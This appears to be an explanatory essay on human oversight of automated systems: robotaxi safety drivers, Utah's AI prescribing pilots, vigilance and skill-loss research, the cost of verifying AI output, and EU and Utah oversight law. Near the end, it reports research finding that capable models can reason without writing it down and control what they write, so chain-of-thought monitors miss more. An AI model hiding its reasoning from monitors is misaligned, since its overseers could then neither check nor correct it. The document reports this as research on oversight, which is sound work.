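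Robotaxi companies withdrew people faster. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, tested its cars with safety drivers, then opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla began carrying customers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it started running some cars there without one. Permit rules and the risk of lawsuits kept safety drivers in the cars while companies gathered evidence that the software was safe. After that, wages gave companies a reason to remove the drivers, since a robotaxi with a driver costs more to run than a taxi. The Teamsters union has tried to keep safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks permanently, but in 2023 and 2024 California's governor vetoed bills that would have required them.

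Some of the human work moved to remote offices. In February 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They give guidance when a car requests help, for example in getting past a blocked lane, but do not normally steer it. That ratio works when few cars need help at once. Waymo had kept people for rare emergencies, but it had too few when a power failure in San Francisco put out many traffic signals in December 2025. So many cars requested confirmation at once that some of them stopped in the road while they waited.

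### Utah's doctors step back in stages

Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health, a New York company, has been able to prescribe acne creams and gels to adults in Utah without an office visit. Everyone involved in the state's test planned in advance for doctors to give up control as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Can the doctor stop a bad prescription in time? |
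|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterward | No |
| Everyone after that | Reviews a sample afterward | No |

Accounts of how doctors review the prescriptions differ. According to the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors approve each early prescription, and a doctor later checks 10 percent of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one doctor at the start and a weekly sample at the end.

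Before the doctors can step back, the AI has to agree with them in 95 percent of cases and cause no serious harm, and the state has to approve in writing. The company already reports agreement above 96 percent in real cases, so the first condition should be easy to meet. The harm condition is stricter, but 500 patients are too few to rule out a rare danger. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 170, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no such case among 500.

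Sampling leaves larger gaps. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong. A doctor who checks a random tenth has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five, and still has to recognize the mistake. Doctors will also review every case that involves a side effect, which should catch some of the errors that sampling misses. This schedule may be reasonable for acne, since the AI can choose only from a fixed list of mild treatments, but it would be much riskier for heart drugs.

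An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions, has moved through its stages less smoothly. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had not been told of any serious safety incident, but a practitioner still had to authorize every request. In April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The pilot was still in its opening phase in November, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

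The law had reserved this work for doctors, but officials could lift that restriction. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signaled it would not intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. Under Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts twelve months, Nolla still may not disclaim responsibility for harm caused by its AI's outputs. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep some doctors checking those outputs, but only as long as the checks prevent more in damages than they cost.

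### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why an overseer's job can get harder as the machine gets better. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not watch an almost unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour.

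Taking over is harder still. Skills fade without use, and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when the overseer needs more skill than an ordinary operator. Bainbridge pointed out that the people who first oversaw automated plants had often run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. Practice also doesn't solve the problem of checking a machine that an employer installed because it makes better decisions than people do, since overseers cannot check its decisions simply by making the same decisions themselves.

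Later experiments support much of this. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system was equally reliable throughout were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. People whose only task was monitoring noticed failures well. The lapses therefore came more from a fairly sensible decision to attend to the tasks that seemed to need it than from laziness. Most overseers also have other tasks.

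Rare errors are also harder to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In 1,000 images, that is 35 missed tools out of 500, compared with 3 out of 10. An AI that makes fewer mistakes can thus be safer overall even though its overseers catch a smaller share of them. But the augmentation period may also end sooner than the earlier example of a person checking 1,000 answers suggests, because in that example the person keeps correcting 60 percent of the mistakes however rare they become.

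Relying on this kind of attention can fail, as it did in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber, which had earlier cut the crew from two employees per car to one and did little to check that the remaining one stayed alert. Having a safety driver did not prevent the accident, but it did determine who took the blame. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and did not charge Uber.

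The evidence on loss of skill is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' ability to fly by hand had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. This is worrying for people who oversee AI, because their work consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking.

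Doctors may lose skills faster. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers adopted AI and in 22.4 percent a few months afterward. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have changed, such as the doctors' workload.

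Overseers can also have a legal reason to defer to the AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When the case involved no AI, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A radiologist who knows this will hesitate to dismiss a flag, even when it looks wrong. The effect disappeared when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In another study, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. If real juries think the same way, the threat of a lawsuit could encourage hospitals to keep having radiologists read scans before seeing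 the AI's flags, which costs more but also keeps them in practice.

### When checking costs more than doing

Even an alert, skilled overseer has limited time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the economy on two costs. The cost of having AI do a task falls quickly with better computers and more data, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls slowly, if at all, because checking takes human time and experience. Catalini and colleagues call the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and they expect it to grow.

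Suppose that a firm has ten experts who each have 30 hours a week to check reports, and that checking one report properly takes an hour. The table shows what happens as AI agents write more reports.

| Reports a week | Share the experts can check properly | Time for each report if they look at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 30% | 18 minutes |
| 3,000 | 10% | 6 minutes |
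| 30,000 | 1% | 36 seconds |

At 3,000 reports a week, the firm can hire 90 more experts, discard most of the reports, or use them without a proper check. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often find it profitable to use the unchecked work, because they keep the gain while other people bear much of the risk. In this example, all ten experts still have their jobs, and the firm could truthfully tell an outsider that people review the AI's output.

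The supply of experts may also shrink. If AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will gain the experience that checking requires, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is consistent with the early stages of this problem.

The loss would take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 100 experts who each work for 30 years after ten years of training, and that the three or four who retire each year are replaced by as many newcomers. If firms halve their junior hiring, the number of experts does not change for ten years, because people already in training keep arriving. It then falls to 75 by year 25 and to 50 by year 40. Once anyone noticed a shortage, training a new expert would take another ten years.

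Existing experts may also help replace themselves. When a senior lawyer corrects an AI's contracts, the corrections can become training data for the next model. Each expert may gain from supplying this data even though experts as a group lose. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse".

The theory's weakest assumption is that checking must remain slow and be done by humans. A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, and a test suite can catch many software faults. Catalini and colleagues answer that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because both may have the same blind spots. They are probably right about a model that reviews its own work. But in Wu and colleagues' medical experiment, treatment plans became safer when models from different companies reviewed one another, so different models do not always share blind spots. Training for people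 could also improve. Simulators already let pilots practice handling emergencies they may never face, and Catalini and colleagues themselves expect simulated practice to help people reach expertise faster.

In AI development, people already rely on machines for most of the watching. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on December 2 that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly found that better models can do more reasoning without writing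 it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor by their written reasoning as they get more capable, though they call their two measures imperfect.

These findings are about AI monitors as well as human ones, which makes them worse news for human overseers. A person who cannot read everything an agent does might still manage by reading what a monitor flags. If the monitor misses more cases, the person never sees them.

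### What the law can require

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act and applies to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on it. Organizations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

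These duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and elevators. By August 2028, today's models may be several generations behind, and employers may have settled into ways of working that are hard to change.

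Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Utah officials published a more exact proposal on November 24, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, a review of medical AI would be "meaningful" only if a licensed clinician evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. A review would not count if the clinician checks only a sample, if the check happens afterward, if the output goes ahead unless the clinician objects, or if the clinician has too many cases or too little time.

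By that definition, the acne pilot has meaningful review for only its first 100 patients. The proposal would still allow the rest of the pilot, but AI could act before a doctor's review, or without one, only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Nolla has. Whoever controls such a system would be liable for malpractice. The officials say the draft is "not set in stone", and hospitals may object to its cost, since requiring a doctor to spend real time on every case would eliminate much of the saving from AI.

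Some critics doubt that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He added that a nominal overseer can make things worse, because an agency may then adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject. The Tempe crash fits his argument, as would the case of the ten experts with 36 seconds for each report.

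Airline pilots are the best evidence on the other side. They have kept their role for decades while autopilots did more and more of the flying, and they still save aircraft. In January 2009 a US Airways jet lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese, and its pilots landed it on the Hudson River with no loss of life. Regulations require two pilots in the cockpit, and they also make airlines pay for the regular simulator sessions and tests that keep pilots capable. Bainbridge had predicted that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training people, because those people would so rarely have to step in. The training is worth the money to airlines because a crash is so costly and so public. An employer whose AI screens job applicants has much less reason to pay for similar training, since few people will ever learn which good applicants the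 system turned down.

Even a well-trained overseer needs a way to show that they are still catching mistakes. Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, so that supervisors can measure how many the screeners notice. The software also makes weapons seem less rare, which should help with the problem that Wolfe and colleagues found. An employer could test its overseers the same way by inserting known mistakes into an AI's output, but the AI Act does not require anyone to measure how many mistakes an overseer catches.
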